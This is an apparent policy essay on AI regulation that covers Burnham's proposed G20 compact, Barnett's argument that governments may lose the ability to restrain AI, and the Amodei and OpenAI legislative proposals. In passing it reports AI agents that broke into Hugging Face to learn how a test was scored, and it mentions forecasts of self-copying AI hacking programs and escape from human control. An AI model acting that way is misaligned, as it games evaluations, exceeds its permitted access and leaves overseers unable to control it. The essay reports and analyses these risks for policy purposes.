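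Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to agree what he calls a Manchester Compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. He accepted that the world could not wait until then to act, and promised that AISI would publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The latest budget had put £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for public services.

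A planned cybersecurity bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it mainly aims to protect computer systems from attackers and would not give AISI a right to examine AI models. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, said that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Britain could do this without the agreement of the other G20 members.

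Burnham linked his warning to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which forced some of its services offline. He said the attack's speed suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If criminals used AI in the attack, that was misuse rather than loss of control. Combining the two dangers makes the warning more vivid, but the government could lose credibility if people later find that the evidence was not about loss of control.

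The arithmetic of delay gives a rough idea of what a year's wait means. Several estimates put the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete at about four months. The time between Burnham's statement and the summit then allows

12 / 4 = 3 doublings, and 2³ = 8.

If a model completes half of all 16-hour tasks today and the trend continues, a successor in November 2027 will complete half of all 128-hour tasks, each of which would take a person more than three working weeks. This projection depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI once measured a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks, but by February it had revised this to less than five. Task length would grow about threefold in a year if it doubled every eight months, and about fivefold if it doubled every five.

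Nobody has a rule for converting task length into the risk of losing control, so an eightfold increase in task length does not mean that AI will be eight times as dangerous. The trend could also slow for any of the reasons AISI gave.

If the trend holds, a rule in the compact written around the models of November 2026 would have to work for models that can do tasks eight times as long by the time leaders sign it. If countries then took two more years to turn it into law, the same trend would allow nine doublings, or 512-fold growth in task length. This is not a forecast, but it is a good reason to write a rule that adjusts when models change.

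### Could governments lose the ability to act?

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that governments have a deadline even if nobody knows when AI will become dangerous. In August, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asked whether they would still be able to restrain AI development if they later decided to. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments may one day want to restrain AI, so the option is worth keeping even if they do not want to use it now.
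2. Restraint is much easier while a dangerous model is still being trained. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model.
3. Some developments would make control of training ineffective, such as chips spreading to unknown places or new methods that need far less computing power.
4. Many of these developments are difficult or impossible to reverse.
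5. Nobody can reliably tell in advance when the point of no return will come.

He concludes that governments should act early to keep the option open by locating existing chips, keeping chip production in few hands, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, requiring companies to report on their models, and starting talks on mutual inspection. He presents these steps as preparations that would cost much less than a halt.

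The lead-time test should also account for Barnett's point that a response can stop working long before the harm begins. If a government can no longer find most of the chips in 2029 and a disaster comes in 2032, a warning in 2030 arrives two years before the disaster but too late for an effective response.

His evidence is strongest on methods that reduce the need for computing power. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needed 1,000 times more computing power than a small hidden group of chips could supply, the gap would close in just over six years at the slow rate and in about 20 months at the fast rate. A government could not plan around so wide a range, which supports Barnett's claim that nobody can see the deadline.

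The hardware is changing more slowly. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make almost all the best chips. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Barnett says this himself, so the window he describes appears to be closing faster for some measures than for others. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the option and classifies five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The reversible ones include political obstacles such as companies' lobbying and countries' refusal to accept inspectors.

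One objection is that an invisible deadline justifies acting at any time. If nobody can tell when it will be too late, the same argument would have applied in 2016 and will still apply in 2036, and it gives a government no basis for deciding how much to spend. Barnett answers that his measures are a small burden compared with losing the option of restraint. That is plausible for reporting rules and research on monitoring, but less so for his proposal to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers, who would have to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Some of those companies also build frontier models, and Barnett lists AI companies' growing influence among the things that could make restraint politically impossible.

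The plan would also let people go on using existing models, because Barnett assumes that none of them is "catastrophically dangerous". That may not stay true, because his definition of the phrase includes any model that can substantially help to build a dangerous one. AISI's figures suggest that the best models are getting closer to meeting this definition, and they may meet it before anyone agrees that they have. Governments would then have to monitor how people use AI as well as how companies train it, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult. Ordering the company to delete the model would not be enough, since copies are easy to make and there is no known way to prove that none remains.

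Sceptics may also doubt that rival powers would ever allow the necessary inspections. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. But those checks came decades after the first bombs, and inspectors counted missiles rather than looking for software. Barnett accepts that leaders are unlikely to agree today but thinks they might if they came to fear a catastrophe. Preparing the inspection methods now would then shorten the response.

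### What Amodei and others asked for

Hours after Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of possible American legislation. The outline, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, would require companies to assess risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any the testers found unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access". Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

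The same night, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a system that shared people's aims could escape human control if nobody understood what it was doing. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. They did not say who would enforce the limits.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Limit on self-improvement |
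|---|---|---|
| AISI's draft standards | The developer | Greater openness about automated research |
| Amodei | The government | Safety thresholds and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI | Not settled | Capability limits that can rise |
| Bill by Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders | The law would forbid it | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI |

Amodei's proposal would provide several of the powers that British members of parliament had found missing two weeks earlier. The waiting period is its most original part, and it would slow progress more the faster AI improved. If a new generation of models takes 180 days to develop, a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow progress by a quarter to a third. If AI cut the development time to 30 days, the same wait would slow progress by two-thirds to three-quarters. The delay would do little good unless evaluators used it to examine the model and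 someone could extend it if they found a problem.

OpenAI's limits require a measure of ability, and the company suggested using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because those scores come from its internal code.

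Casar, a Democratic congressman, thought slowing down was not enough. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote. Amodei had rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, but the company would make that judgment itself, with a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

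### Late, timely or exaggerated?

The order of events supports the case that the warnings came late. When AISI wrote to Burnham, more than four months after agents had broken into Hugging Face, the government still had no power to stop a model. AISI thinks progress could speed up in 2027. If it does, and the acceleration is equally likely to begin on any day of that year, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will begin before the leaders meet in Manchester on 27 November. Even a compact agreed that day would not bind companies until countries made it law.

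But the warnings look better timed if the harm is still years away, since faster research is not itself a catastrophe. AISI wrote within about three months of the company figures it relied on. The known incidents were serious enough to show weaknesses in companies' precautions, and people could still repair them. A legal right to examine models could also take effect much sooner than a system of international inspection. A government that wanted this power could have it well before the summit if a bill had been drafted in advance, as one was for the pandemic. A year may be far too short to set up a worldwide system for tracking chips.

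Others could reasonably call the warnings exaggerated. The figures on automated research come largely from companies that benefit when investors believe their products are powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that November. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance of AI threatening humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That is a personal judgement, and he also considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He feared superintelligence arising from self-improvement, which nobody has observed.

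This criticism is stronger against forecasts about 2027 than against the incidents. Hugging Face had no commercial reason to invent an attack on itself, and METR examined the attack independently. The companies' interests are also mixed, since a chief executive who wants to impress investors does not need to ask for the government to have the power to block his models. Still, an agent that breaks into a company to learn how a test is scored is very different from one that nobody can ever stop, and evidence of the break-in does not establish how likely an unstoppable agent is.

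Some of the forecasts will soon be tested. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that he expected a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027, some of which could be extremely severe and involve AI programs that copy themselves. He did not say how many incidents he meant, so people may still disagree at the end of 2027 about whether he was right.
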